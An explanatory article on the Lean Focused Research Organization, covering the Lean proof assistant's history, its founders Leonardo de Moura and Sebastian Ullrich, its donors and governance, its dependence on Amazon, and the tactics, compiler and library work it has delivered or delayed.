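# The Lean Focused Research Organization: its founding, Leonardo de Moura's leadership and its mission

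## What is Lean, and why did it need an organization of its own?

The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) is a nonprofit that develops Lean, an open-source programming language and proof assistant. A proof assistant is software that checks, step by step, a mathematical proof written by a person or an AI. Leonardo de Moura, a computer scientist, started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. In July 2023, he and Sebastian Ullrich, his main collaborator on the current version, Lean 4, founded the Lean FRO within Convergent Research, a US nonprofit that launches focused research organizations. They gave it five years to improve Lean and make its development self-supporting.

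Such software is useful to mathematicians because ordinary proofs leave out details. The Sloan Foundation explains in *Convergent Research* (2023), its description of a grant for the new organization, that readers trust a theorem because they believe mathematicians could fill in the missing details if asked. That belief gets shakier as proofs get longer, and even famous mathematicians sometimes admit that they are not sure their own argument is right. Engineers use Lean for formal verification, which means proving that a program or chip meets its specification.

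### How Lean checks a proof

The user states a theorem in Lean's language, then proves it by writing out the proof directly, naming the facts it rests on, or by using tactics, which are commands that build part of a proof automatically. Lean translates the statement and proof into a much plainer internal language. The translated proof, called a proof term, makes every step explicit. Lean then sends it to the kernel, the small part of Lean that users rely on to trust finished proofs. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks proof terms.

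Lean is based on dependent type theory, a logic in which a statement is a type and a proof of that statement is an object of that type. Checking a proof is therefore similar to the type checking that many compilers do, such as making sure that a program does not pass text to a function that takes a number.

It is obvious that if a and b are natural numbers and a ≤ b, then a ≤ b + 1. Here is that statement in Lean, with a proof that uses a rule by name.

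```
example (a b : Nat) (h : a ≤ b) : a ≤ b + 1 := Nat.le.step h
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, and `h` labels the assumption that a ≤ b. The proof is the part after `:=`, `Nat.le.step h`. Lean defines ≤ by two rules, according to the *Natural Numbers* chapter of its manual. Every number n satisfies n ≤ n, and if n ≤ m, then n ≤ m + 1. The second rule is called `Nat.le.step`, and the proof applies it to `h`. The kernel has to confirm that the rule, with a for n and b for m, requires a proof of a ≤ b, that `h` is such a proof, and that the result matches the statement. The last check takes a little calculation because the rule actually yields a ≤ succ b, where succ b is the successor of b, and the kernel must work out that b + 1 is the same number.

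A user could also use a more general lemma from Lean's *Init.Data.Nat.Basic*, a file of basic facts about natural numbers: if n ≤ m, then n ≤ m + k. The kernel would then check that k = 1 gives the right statement. It would not recheck the lemma's own proof, which it checked when the lemma was added to the library.

The other way is to name no rule at all.

```
example (a b : Nat) (h : a ≤ b) : a ≤ b + 1 := by omega
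```

The tactic omega handles linear arithmetic, meaning problems about whole numbers that involve adding, comparing and multiplying by fixed numbers. It works by contradiction. To prove that a ≤ b + 1 when a ≤ b, it supposes that a is greater than b + 1, which would make b + 1 smaller than b, an impossibility. It keeps a justification for each inequality and, according to Lean's source documentation, uses these to construct a proof term once it has found a contradiction. Omega can fail on true statements because it is not yet a full decision procedure, according to Lean's *Tactic Reference*.

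This time the kernel receives a longer and uglier term than `Nat.le.step h`, because the proof is by contradiction. It checks the term by the same rules as before and does not check omega itself. A bug in omega can make the tactic fail or produce a term that the kernel rejects, but it cannot get a false theorem past a correct kernel. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* concludes more generally that a program of any complexity may search for a proof without adding to what a reader has to trust, because it must supply a proof in the kernel's language. The same applies to a language model that writes Lean.

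Kernel checking has limits. The tactic `native_decide` runs compiled code and accepts the answer through an extra axiom, so anyone who relies on it has to trust the whole compiler as well. The kernel is itself a C++ program and could contain mistakes, so Lean lets users export their proofs and recheck them with separate programs. According to Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, there are independent versions of the kernel in Rust and in Lean. No checker can detect that a user has stated the wrong theorem, and Lean's guide to validating proofs cautions that a successful check means something only if the formal statement matches the intended one. If the user in the example had typed a ≤ a + 1 by mistake, the kernel would have accepted a proof of that instead.

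Lean is also a programming language, so one file can hold both a working program and a theorem about it. In *How the Lean language brings math to coding and coding to math*, de Moura (2024) presents a short function that joins two lists, then proves that the length of the joined list is the sum of the two original lengths. The proof proceeds by induction and uses the omega tactic for the final arithmetic.

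### From the first commit to the port of Mathlib

The first commit to Lean's code repository dates from July 2013. De Moura had previously worked on Z3, a solver that settles logical problems automatically, and he did not have mathematicians in mind as Lean's audience. De Moura and Ullrich (2021) recalled in *Lean 4* that the project began with "very different goals". Lean was meant to be a library for automating proofs in other systems, such as Coq and Isabelle. The project still has one of its early aims, which its official history describes as combining the trust that a small kernel provides with the convenience of automatic solvers like Z3.

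*A Decade of Lean* (de Moura, 2025) names a mathematician, Jeremy Avigad, as Lean's first user. Lean's designers made the classical logic of ordinary mathematics the default. Avigad, Rob Lewis and many others wrote a first mathematics library for Lean 2 in 2015. Lean 3, officially released in January 2017, let users program their own tactics in Lean. Six months later, members of the community started Mathlib, a single large shared library of formalized mathematics. By September 2022, it had 99,058 theorems and 275 contributors, according to *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Brasca, 2022). Because everything is in one library, a number theorist can use an algebraist's definitions without translating them, but a change to basic material can break much more advanced proofs, so somebody has to keep repairing the library.

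The project that made Lean's name among research mathematicians was the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, was not entirely sure of one of his own proofs, which was long and very intricate. Johan Commelin, a mathematician and Lean user, was interested in formalizing it but feared that after a year or two of work his colleagues would shrug and reply that Scholze had already proved it. He asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the importance of the job, and Scholze did so in a blog post on 5 December 2020, as Quanta Magazine (2021) reported. The Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment* update puts the first milestone in June 2021. The whole theorem took another year: Commelin's draft *blogpost* (2022) gives the date of completion as 14 July 2022. (The timeline on Lean FRO's *About* page has July 2021, but the press articles it lists there covered the first milestone.)

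While the community was formalizing all this in Lean 3, de Moura and Ullrich were working on its replacement, Lean 4, which they had started in 2018. Lean 3's core was in C++, so users who wanted to change something basic, such as how Lean reads its input, had to alter the C++ code. Tactics were also slow, because Lean 3 interpreted them instead of compiling them. De Moura and Ullrich rewrote most of the system in Lean itself, with a compiler that turns Lean programs into C. According to Lean's 2022 slides, Lean 4 could compile itself by the end of 2020. *The Lean 4 Theorem Prover and Programming Language* says that users can now modify and extend nearly every layer, from the parser to the tactics to the code generator, in the language they already use for their proofs. The official kernel is an exception, because it is still in C++.

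Lean 4 could not read Lean 3 files, so the community had to move all of Mathlib to Lean 4. They finished the move in July 2023, the same month de Moura and Ullrich founded the Lean FRO. Lean 4.0 was not officially released until September. Mathlib, with about 100,000 theorems, therefore already depended on a system that had no finished first release and was the work of a very small core team.

### Work that universities and companies left undone

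The Sloan Foundation said that in 2023 Lean still needed better automation, support for larger projects, greater ease of use, and a way to keep the project going. The foundation said it had "found out years ago" that the usual academic structures and incentives do not suit such tasks, and gave this as the motivation for launching an FRO.

Sloan did not spell the argument out, but it is easy to complete. Universities hire and promote people for new results. Someone who spends a year making Lean faster, or writing its manual and answering bug reports, may help thousands of users but publish almost nothing. Ullrich worked on Lean 4 at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and could write his dissertation about its design because designing a new theorem prover counts as research, while maintaining it for the next ten years mostly does not. Sloan gave no figures and was explaining its own grant,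 so its claim is best read as a funder's experience with open-source projects.

Academic incentives cannot fully explain why Lean needed its own organization, since de Moura developed it at a company. Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick, who founded Convergent Research in 2021, argue with colleagues in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025) that industry and venture capital have little incentive to produce research tools that are open to everyone, while universities generally lack the engineering teams to build them.

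De Moura writes that extensibility was particularly important in Lean's first ten years, when resources were limited, because the community could add to the system without coordinating with its developers. This approach works well for new tactics and libraries, but it seems less suited to producing a fast compiler or a complete manual, which need a few people to work on them full time and take responsibility for the result.

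### An organization with an end date

Convergent Research addresses gaps like this with focused research organizations (FROs), which Marblestone and colleagues describe as nonprofit start-ups, each with a single bottleneck to remove. When they launched their first FROs, they looked for projects that would need 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20–50 million and three to seven years. The product has to be a public good, such as an open dataset or a tool that any laboratory can use, and the problem has to be one that no university lab, company or government institution could address. E11 Bio, for instance, is trying to make mapping brain wiring a hundred times cheaper. Convergent says on its *About us* page that it has raised almost $400 million and launched almost a dozen FROs, and that it also provides them with governance and operational support.

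Marblestone and colleagues identified Lean early in their search for such gaps. They suspected that better infrastructure for mathematics would have wide benefits, because so much other science depends on mathematics. At first they planned focused research organizations around precise numerical milestones set years ahead, as the US defense research agency DARPA does. With experience, they have come to prefer a fixed long-term aim and near-term goals that the team revises several times a year, which is much closer to how people develop software.

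The end date suits a programming language less well. Another Convergent FRO, EvE Bio, has released a large dataset of how approved drugs interact with human receptor proteins, which will remain useful after the project ends. Lean would become less usable without continued maintenance. Operating systems change, users keep finding bugs, and each new version can break old proofs that someone then has to fix. This work grows as more people use Lean, because every new project adds to what a future release might break. Unusually for an FRO, Lean also had ten years of history and a devoted community before the organization existed, so the team was never going to be able to deliver a finished product and leave.

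Convergent's founders urge each FRO to plan from the start for what comes afterwards, which might be a permanent foundation, a state-supported service, a company or something in between. The plan for Lean is an independent Lean Foundation. According to the Sloan Foundation, other major open-source projects it supported have made the same move successfully. That precedent is somewhat encouraging, but while a foundation need not have an end date, it needs income every year, so a Lean Foundation would have to find backers willing to keep paying for upkeep.

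De Moura credits Convergent with raising philanthropic money and writes that it would have been difficult to drive Lean forward without it. He runs the organization that received the money, but the claim is plausible given how few resources Lean had before. The FRO model suits Lean's backlog, since a full-time team can write a manual or a new compiler within five years. It suits maintenance less well, because that work is ongoing and the model covers only a few years of salaries before the organization must find other funding.

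## Who founded, leads and pays for the Lean FRO?

De Moura and Ullrich worked on the proposal for the Lean FRO in early 2023, when Microsoft was losing interest in Lean. Microsoft Research had paid for Lean for almost ten years as a research project rather than a product. De Moura (2025) recalls in *The Making of Lean* that he was the only person working on Lean full-time during the development of Lean 3.

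De Moura also needed managers who would protect the Lean project. Tom Ball, who had done so, returned to a non-managerial job in 2019. De Moura credits a younger researcher, Daniel Selsam, with saving the project that year. Selsam proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest to build an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and announced that he would use Lean for it. The laboratory's director loved the idea. By early 2022, with the Liquid Tensor Experiment going well, de Moura had permission to hire a program manager and two engineers, one of them Ullrich.

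In August 2022, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to Microsoft's leaders. Within a few months, de Moura writes, "everything is about AI", and the economy had also turned down. Microsoft cancelled Ullrich's post, but the other engineer, Gabriel Ebner, had already signed his contract. The mathematician Michael Freedman wrote to the leadership that Lean was one of the most important projects Microsoft Research had ever produced. According to de Moura, they ignored him. Nobody knew whether the FRO proposal would be funded, and Jeremy Avigad, Lean's first user, tried to cheer de Moura up by telling him it had been a good run and they had learned a lot.

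Freedman and de Moura left Microsoft on the same day in March 2023. *Moving to AWS*, the farewell that de Moura (2023) posted on Lean's public chat on 9 April, does not mention the quarrel. He thanked Microsoft for 17 years of support, announced that he would join Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, the next day, and promised to keep leading Lean from there. People rarely air grievances in a farewell, so the two accounts can both be honest, but the account of the crisis comes from de Moura himself, who gave it more than two years later.

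The Lean FRO was announced on 25 July 2023. In Lean FRO's *Mission* (2023), the founders set out its five-year mission and thanked three backers: Simons Foundation International, the Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin. Work began in August, the first month of its first roadmap, which is probably why some of its pages date the founding to July and others to August.

### The two founders

De Moura is the FRO's chief architect. He worked at SRI International, a research institute in California, before joining Microsoft Research in 2006. Convergent Research's short profile *Leonardo de Moura* credits him as the main architect of four automated reasoning tools, of which Z3 and Lean are the best known. The programming languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery gave its software award to Z3 in 2015 and to Lean in 2025.

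De Moura started Lean because of Z3's limitations. A user gives Z3 a set of constraints, and it either finds values that satisfy them all or reports that none exist. This is very useful for finding bugs. For example, if a program has a security hole on one of its paths, Z3 can look for an input that sends the program down that path. If Z3 establishes that no such input exists, the program can never take that path. Microsoft's testing tool SAGE used Z3 in this way and caught thousands of defects.

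Proving that a program has no bugs at all was harder. In *Creator of Lean*, a 2026 interview with The Peterman Post, de Moura explains that users complained to him when Z3 couldn't find proofs they already knew. They could do little to help it, because Z3 in effect offers a single step, "solve". Changing "A and B" to "B and A" could make a proof fail. In Lean, users can spell out as many steps as necessary and leave the rest to automation. Kevin Hartnett, whose history of Lean, *The Proof in the Code*, came out in June 2026, also tells Publishers Weekly in *Truth Machine* (2026) that de Moura wanted Lean for checking software.

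Ullrich, the head of engineering, joined the project in 2015. That April he wrote to Avigad that Lean was the first prover based on dependent type theory that he could imagine switching to from Isabelle. Two weeks later he sent his first code contribution, and de Moura's reaction was "Today I am crying of happiness". In his slides from the FRO's first months, *The Lean Focused Research Organization*, Ullrich planned to tag a release candidate at the start of each month, test other people's Lean projects against it, and publish the stable version at the end of the month.

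De Moura also works at AWS as a senior principal applied scientist and serves as the FRO's chief architect "in his spare time", according to Convergent's profile. That phrase is hard to take literally, because he and Kim Morrison wrote grind, a large new proof automation tactic that Lean users received in August 2025, and in the 2026 interview he talks about a change he had been making to Lean the day before. Lean had also become a strategic open-source project at Amazon by November 2023, according to the Lean FRO's *Monthly Community Meeting* (2023) slides for that month. Some of his work on Lean is therefore probably part of his Amazon job, though neither organization says how his hours are divided.

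De Moura's title at AWS may have changed recently. The Lean FRO still listed him as a senior principal applied scientist in September 2026, but Lorica (2026) introduced him as a vice president and distinguished scientist in an October podcast, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* De Moura may have been promoted that autumn, or Lorica may have made a mistake, since Byron Cook, who founded the AWS group in which de Moura works, has the same title. De Moura did not correct it in the published transcript, which makes a promotion somewhat more likely.

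### Board and staff

The Lean FRO set up a board of directors and a strategic advisory board in its first year. As of late 2025, it listed three directors: de Moura, Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University, and Adam Marblestone, the head of Convergent Research. The five strategic advisers were de Moura, Simone Severini of AWS, Lars Bergstrom of Google, the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich, and Corinna Calhoun of the FRO. Kontorovich was still an adviser in June 2026, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

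The board is like a start-up's, with a founder, the head of the parent organization, and an old friend who knows the product well. It can presumably decide things quickly, but it seems less suited to overruling de Moura, who is chief architect, director and adviser at once, and who was friends with Avigad before Lean had a working version.

In slides from 2023, Ullrich promised three more hires by the end of the year. Joachim Breitner, a programming language specialist, was among those who joined that autumn. In *Joining the Lean FRO*, Breitner (2023) called working on donors' money, with no commercial return expected, "a very comfortable situation to be in". He also liked that Lean already had users, so somebody would probably be happy about any improvement he made.

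By the summer of 2024, the Lean FRO had hired eleven people. De Moura counted 19 people on the team in December 2025 and 20 the following month in *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026). His December list included the founders, Breitner, Morrison, David Christiansen, Kyle Miller, Sebastian Graf, Marc Huisinga and Mac Malone. Huisinga took charge of Lean's editor support at the start, and Malone took charge of its build system.

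The FRO was largely the Lean group that Microsoft had begun to assemble and then stopped funding. In 2022, before the FRO existed, de Moura used Microsoft's money to commission a book on Lean programming from Christiansen, bring in Malone as an intern, and hire Morrison to work on the port of Mathlib. These three and Ullrich, whose Microsoft post had fallen through, became the core of the new team.

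Morrison's path also shows how much de Moura's relations with Lean's users had improved. In 2017, mathematicians were asking for changes faster than a single full-time developer could make them. De Moura told Avigad that he was ignoring Morrison because he would otherwise have to spend all his time on those requests. He thought of the community as "a bunch of entitled brats", some of whom were threatening to take the code and develop their own version. He and Ullrich began Lean 4 the next year in a private repository, which they opened up in 2021. De Moura made peace with the community in 2022.

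Money for staff removed much of the cause of that conflict, but the founders still keep tight control over the core of Lean. In their November 2023 slides, they contrasted a "cathedral", where a few experts build to a plan, with a "bazaar", where anyone can contribute. Mathlib is closer to the bazaar. Users can submit formal requests for changes to the core, and 60 of the 85 submitted by then were still open. The founders warned in the slides that a few thumbs up did not amount to strong community support. In the first roadmap, the FRO asked newcomers to start on less critical parts of the system and reserved some work, such as speeding up the translation of proofs for the kernel, for its own team. Central control makes sense for software on which every proof depends, but it means that users influence Lean mainly by persuading the people who run it.

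### The donors

Of the three original backers, only the Sloan Foundation has published an amount. It gave $1,967,868 in 2023, formally to Convergent Research, with Marblestone as the responsible investigator. The amounts from Simons Foundation International and Merkin are undisclosed. In its first annual review, the FRO added Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate money, to its list of donors, but the size of that gift is also undisclosed.

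The first large gift whose amount was made public came in July 2025 from Alex Gerko, the founder and chief executive of the trading firm XTX Markets. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, $5 million went to the FRO and $5 million was for Mathlib, through a new Mathlib Initiative at Renaissance Philanthropy, a separate nonprofit. News reports and the FRO's own history often give only the $10 million total. The split takes some of the burden of Mathlib's growth off the FRO. It also means that two organizations now raise money for the same body of software, quite possibly from the same donors.

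Companies that use Lean began donating to the Lean FRO in 2026. Harmonic, a start-up whose AI system Aristotle checks its answers with Lean, gave $300,000 in February. Harmonic explained in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* that it donated because its product depends on Lean. The word "inaugural" suggests that more donations may follow.

Amazon followed in July with what its executives called the largest single donation in the FRO's history. They did not name a sum. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* quotes them only as promising "substantial, long-term financial support". If they are right, the gift exceeds Gerko's $5 million, but "long-term" could mean that Amazon will pay it over several years. In September, the Lean FRO reported additional support from Gerko's company, XTX Markets, again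 without an amount, so Gerko and XTX together may have given more than Amazon.

The published gifts to the FRO add up to about $7.3 million. If each team member costs $200,000 a year including overheads, which is a guess, twenty people would cost $4 million a year, and the published gifts would last less than two years. Five years at that size would cost $20 million, the bottom of the range that Convergent had in mind for its first FROs. The FRO must therefore depend heavily on undisclosed gifts, and outsiders cannot tell how many years of work are already funded.

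### Self-supporting by August 2028

According to the FRO's first roadmap, the planned Lean Foundation would be modeled on the foundations behind Linux and the programming language Rust, which are funded largely by fees from companies that rely on the software. De Moura gave a date for the change in his January 2026 talk, saying that the FRO "must reach self-sustainability in August 2028".

That is still the most recent date on record, although the organization now says less about it. In July 2026, Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* page still had the "5-year mission". By September, the FRO's own About page had a nearly identical sentence without "5-year". The first roadmap discussed financial independence and the move to a foundation, but the roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 mentions neither. This is weak evidence of a change of mind, because the newer roadmap is purely technical.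 In that roadmap, however, the FRO also switched from yearly plans to six-month ones, which are too short to cover building a foundation. It gave the speed of change in its field as the reason.

The FRO has not published a definition of "self-sustaining" precise enough to check whether it has succeeded. Its first roadmap mentions strategies for long-term funding and a sustainable financial model but gives no budget or income target. If Lean follows the pattern of the Rust and Linux foundations, it needs to persuade enough companies that paying for it costs less than doing without it, and does not need to sell anything.

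A Lean Foundation would have many potential corporate donors. The FRO's history of Lean reports many results from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the only companies it records as donors are Harmonic, Amazon and XTX Markets. One gift of $300,000 would pay for less than a month of a $4 million annual budget. Amazon's promise of long-term support looks most like the income a foundation would need. With about twenty months left, the plan may well work, but on present evidence the foundation would at first depend heavily on one company.

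### How independent is Lean of Amazon?

Amazon employs de Moura, the chief architect, who holds one of the three board seats. It has also made the largest gift, and as of late 2025 two of the five strategic advisers were its employees. Amazon has a strong commercial interest in Lean. AWS uses Lean to verify both Cedar, a language for specifying who may access what, and the policy system that keeps customers' AI agents within set limits. One AWS team has written a compiler for Amazon's AI chips in half a million lines of Lean.

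Cook and his colleague Shawn Bice gave two reasons why Amazon does not develop Lean itself. They said that people find a proof easier to trust when they can examine the tools behind it, and that customers, auditors and regulators can do this with tools that a community governs. They added that Lean becomes more useful to Amazon as more people write libraries and proofs for it. De Moura's reason was that Lean's strength comes from contributors across mathematics, computer science and physics, and that an independent nonprofit ensures that this community keeps growing.

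Most of this is an argument for open source rather than independence, since auditors could inspect Lean just as well if Amazon owned the project and published the code. De Moura's point about contributors does support independence, because engineers at Google or Microsoft might hesitate to build on a tool that a competitor controls. The best reason for independence, which neither man gave in the interview, is that Lean nearly lost its funding at Microsoft because the company's priorities changed within a few months, and Amazon's could change too.

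The FRO would be better placed to survive such a change than Lean was in 2023. If Amazon moved de Moura to other work, Lean would lose its architect but keep Ullrich and an experienced team that works for the FRO. Lean's users have also coped without de Moura before. While he and Ullrich were busy with Lean 4, Ebner and the community maintained their own version of Lean 3 and kept building Mathlib with it. Losing Amazon's money would probably do more damage, at least until other companies contribute as much.

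So far there is little sign that Amazon is steering Lean toward its own needs. De Moura's SymM, a framework for verifying software, is a fair test because he started it himself and AWS would benefit from it. It grew out of a hackathon at Google in December 2025, and he designed it to serve both Amazon's Strata and Aeneas, which Microsoft uses to verify its cryptographic code. The FRO's current roadmap also includes a good deal of work on Mathlib and on tools for writing mathematical papers, which are of no obvious use to a cloud computing company. But that roadmap came out only a few weeks after Amazon's gift, so the plans for 2027 and 2028 will better show how much influence the money has bought.

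## What did the Lean FRO promise to build, and what has it delivered?

In 2023, the FRO set four technical goals: scalability, usability, documentation and proof automation. Scalability means that Lean stays fast when a project grows as large as Mathlib. Usability mostly means removing "paper cuts", the team's name for small annoyances such as misleading error messages. Good documentation lets a newcomer look things up instead of asking on Lean's public chat. Proof automation reduces the number of proof steps the user has to write out.

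In its first roadmap, the Lean FRO chose five measures of progress:

- monthly active users, based on data from GitHub, Lean's chat and its website
- university and other courses that use Lean
- packages, meaning Lean libraries and programs that other people can reuse
- build time, the time Lean takes to compile and check one million lines of code
- the overhead factor, the length of a proof in Lean divided by its length in prose

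The numbers of users, courses and packages measure Lean's popularity, which could rise for reasons that have little to do with the FRO. Only build time and the overhead factor measure Lean itself.

The FRO wrote that the overhead factor was often above 20 because users had to supply details even for trivial steps. At that rate, a ten-line argument takes more than 200 lines of Lean. If better automation cut the factor to 5, the same argument would take 50. Engineers who verify software have a similar problem. In *We have proof automation now*, the software engineer Langley (2026) cites the team that verified seL4, an operating system kernel. The team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the code, and needed more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C.

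### The first two years

According to the Lean FRO's review, the team merged 1,545 changes and closed 406 issues, which are mostly bug reports and requests, in the year to July 2024. Monthly active users rose 49%, courses 89% and packages 372%. The review gives no starting figures for these percentages, so it is hard to tell how many people or packages they represent. Some of the rise in packages may come from better counting. The FRO had relied on GitHub labels and planned to switch to Reservoir, the package registry it launched that year.

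The FRO did less well on the two measures of Lean itself. It reported no improvement in build time, which it called "a more complex metric to optimize". It also concluded that it could not calculate the overhead factor reliably. The factor depends on the field of mathematics and on how terse the prose version is. The FRO said it was looking for another way to measure how much work automation saves, but de Moura's long overview of January 2026 has no such figure.

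Mathlib also suffered several efficiency regressions, and the FRO admitted in its review that its improvements to Lean had directly caused some of the library's technical problems. It had been slow to respond to new users and had not finished the reference manual. The review led the FRO to put more staff and money into Mathlib in its second year.

For that year, the Lean FRO promised the manual, a module system, parallel processing of Lean files and a new automation tactic, grind. It would also write a new compiler if it had time. It delivered grind and the compiler in version 4.22, which came out two weeks after the year ended. Lean FRO (2025) called that release the culmination of the roadmap. In October 2025, Breitner (2025) also listed the manual, parallelism and the module system as new in *Report from the FRO*, though making modules ready for ordinary users was still planned.

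One promise from the first year took much longer. The FRO wanted to let users download prebuilt packages, because building a large one from source is slow. It planned to complete this "cloud cache" in year 2, then listed more cloud caching for year 3. De Moura reported in January 2026 that Lake, Lean's build tool, could now share built files remotely. Moving Lean itself and Mathlib to the new system was still a goal for 2026. Mathlib had its own cache, so its users could wait for the move.

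### How bv_decide and grind work

The FRO's first-year automation included omega, the tactic for linear arithmetic, and the first version of bv_decide. Bv_decide proves facts about bitvectors, the fixed-length strings of zeros and ones that computers use for numbers. De Moura (2026), in *From Decision Procedures to Proof Automation in Lean*, applies it to two programs that count the ones in a 32-bit number. The obvious program checks each bit in turn. The other is faster because it shifts and adds groups of bits at once, but it is hard to tell from its code that it counts ones. Bv_decide proves that the two programs agree on all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs.

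bv_decide can prove that two programs agree on every input without trying the inputs one by one. It translates the claim into a formula about single bits and uses an outside program, CaDiCaL, to search for an input on which the programs disagree. If CaDiCaL establishes that there is none, it outputs a certificate, which a checker written in Lean verifies. The checker has been proved correct, so a bug in CaDiCaL cannot produce a false theorem. Henrik Böving of the FRO did most of the work on bv_decide, building on a checker by Josh Clune, an intern at AWS. In January 2026, de Moura said that bv_decide solved 96% of a standard set of bitvector problems. The best specialized solver, Bitwuzla, solved 99%.

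Grind is for more varied problems. De Moura compares it to a whiteboard on which several solvers write the facts they derive, so that each can use what the others have found. One of his examples concerns three numbers with

a + b + c = 3, a² + b² + c² = 5 and a³ + b³ + c³ = 7.

Let f be any function that turns such numbers into natural numbers. The claim is that f(a⁴ + b⁴) + f(9 − c⁴) is not 1. Grind always works by contradiction, so it starts by assuming the sum is 1.

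1. The ring solver, which does algebra with polynomials, combines the three equations and derives a⁴ + b⁴ = 9 − c⁴. For ordinary numbers, a person can check this by hand. The equations give ab + bc + ca = 2 and abc = −2/3, and a standard identity then gives a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = 3·7 − 2·5 − (2/3)·3 = 9.
2. Congruence closure, a method for tracking which expressions are equal, uses the fact that equal inputs give equal outputs. Therefore f(a⁴ + b⁴) and f(9 − c⁴) are the same natural number. Call it n.
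3. The integer solver now has n + n = 1. No natural number satisfies this, so the assumption was false.

No single solver could have completed the proof. The ring solver has no rule for f, and the integer solver cannot derive fourth powers from cubes. As with omega, the result is an ordinary proof term that the kernel checks.

Grind can also apply lemmas from a library if someone has annotated them to show when they are useful. Annotation is a bottleneck. De Moura thinks most mathematicians can write proofs but not good annotations. By January 2026, five months after grind's release, Mathlib contained more than 2,800 uses of it, which is a decent start but still only about one for every hundred theorems.

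Grind is the wrong tool for some problems. A Sudoku with 200 yes-or-no variables would overwhelm it with thousands or millions of cases, and users should try bv_decide instead, according to *The grind tactic* in the official manual, The Lean Language Reference. It is harder to predict what grind will do with less extreme problems. In *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the hand-tuned rules by which it picks lemmas and splits a proof into cases. Learned rules that helped with one proof could break another, so replacing the originals usually gained almost nothing. They did better by intervening only after grind had failed, but their lookahead method proved just five of the theorems on which grind had timed out. Four models for predicting the right case split did no better than chance.

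Langley describes this sort of unpredictability in F\*, another language for verified programs. An automatic solver can run for hours on a slightly harder problem, and experienced users learn to write everything in a way that suits the solver. When Grind fails, it at least reports why, and users can switch to an interactive mode to guide it.

### Compiler, modules and libraries

The new compiler is less visible to users. It is written in Lean and replaces one written in C++, so only the kernel and the runtime (the code that supports Lean programs while they run) are still in C or C++. Work began in late 2022, stopped, and resumed in 2025. De Moura says the switch fixed some long-standing bugs and made further optimizations easier to write.

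Mathlib's users are more likely to notice the module system. Authors can mark which parts of a file other files may see, so Lean no longer has to load every proof in a library to use its theorems. The memory needed to open all of Mathlib fell from 6 GB to 3 GB, a big difference on an ordinary laptop. Building Mathlib also takes fewer processor instructions. De Moura lists six versions between early 2025 and January 2026 that each cut the number by between 2.2% and 9.7%. The total reduction is about a fifth if the versions he leaves out changed nothing. More than a third of it came from Jovan Gerbscheid, an outside contributor.

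The FRO wants Lean's standard library, Std, to be as comprehensive as Rust's, with proofs that its main components work. Std already has verified versions of common data structures such as hash maps. In April 2026 it gained an HTTP server, the program that answers requests from web browsers, which the FRO had included in its plans for both year 2 and year 3. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes using Lean to build a complete blogging site that has to pass an existing set of tests, and calls the result "somewhat" ready for production. The site uses Std's server, but the community is still writing other software such a site needs, including database drivers.

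Reservoir helps people find Lean packages. Since December 2025, users have been able to request a range of versions, and Lake picks the newest one that fits, according to the release notes *Lean 4.26.0 (2025-12-13)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2025). This helps when a new version of Lean breaks old packages.

Verso, which the FRO first released in January 2024, is a tool for writing documents that contain Lean code. It produces both a website and a PDF from one source, and readers can hover over code to see its type or the state of a proof. The FRO used Verso for the overdue reference manual and its new website, and moved two existing Lean textbooks to it. It also rewrote some of Lean's worst error messages. One used to refer to "metavariables", which meant nothing to most beginners. Users can now see from the new version what missing information Lean needs to continue.

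### The third year's missed deadlines

Year 3 was less successful. The Lean FRO had promised a long list of products by July 2026, and its plan for September 2026 to February 2027 includes the ones it still had to finish.

| Promised for July 2026 | Position in the next roadmap |
|---|---|
| Code formatter | Due by February 2027 |
| Release candidate for Std 1.0 | Basic modules "close to stabilization" by February 2027 |
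| Compiler support for stack allocation, a cheaper way to store short-lived data | Design first, coding from early 2027 |
| New do-notation, for writing step-by-step programs | Completion due by February 2027 |
| First version of a web platform | Workbench in beta testing with outside users |
| Examples of calling Lean from C, Rust and Python | Python tool public but limited, other languages later |
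| Counterexample generator, to show why a claim is false | No mention |
| Single tactic to replace several rewriting tactics | No mention |

The FRO has come closest to keeping its promise with the Workbench, which runs Lean in a browser with nothing to install. Gerko's gift paid for this work, so it had its own team. The compiler delay is more surprising, because the FRO had named "aggressive compiler performance work" as a priority for year 3. The FRO now says the remaining changes are deep and should not be rushed.

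Part of the explanation is probably that the team took on projects it had not planned. Work on SymM, de Moura's framework for verifying software, began four months into year 3. The early results are good. Velvet, a program verifier built in Lean, used to be about three times slower than Dafny, an established verification language. After an FRO intern moved Velvet to SymM, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks, according to slides that the Lean FRO presented in June 2026. Someone who wants to verify a large program would probably rather have SymM than a unified rewriting tactic, but SymM is less help to people who had planned around the roadmap.

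The FRO has been much more reliable about releases. Ullrich originally planned one version a month. *Lean 4.37.0-rc1 (2026-11-18)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) lists 24 new versions in the 25 months from November 2024 to November 2026, not counting small fixes.

### Waiting for the formatter

A formatter lays out code in a standard style, so contributors don't have to fix spaces and line breaks by hand. In a June update, Lean (2022) had already assigned someone to write one, a year before the FRO existed. In June 2025, Böving said on Lean's chat that the work would be part of the FRO's roadmap "at some point", and Willem vanhulle, a user, asked how many months that meant (vanhulle and Böving, 2025).

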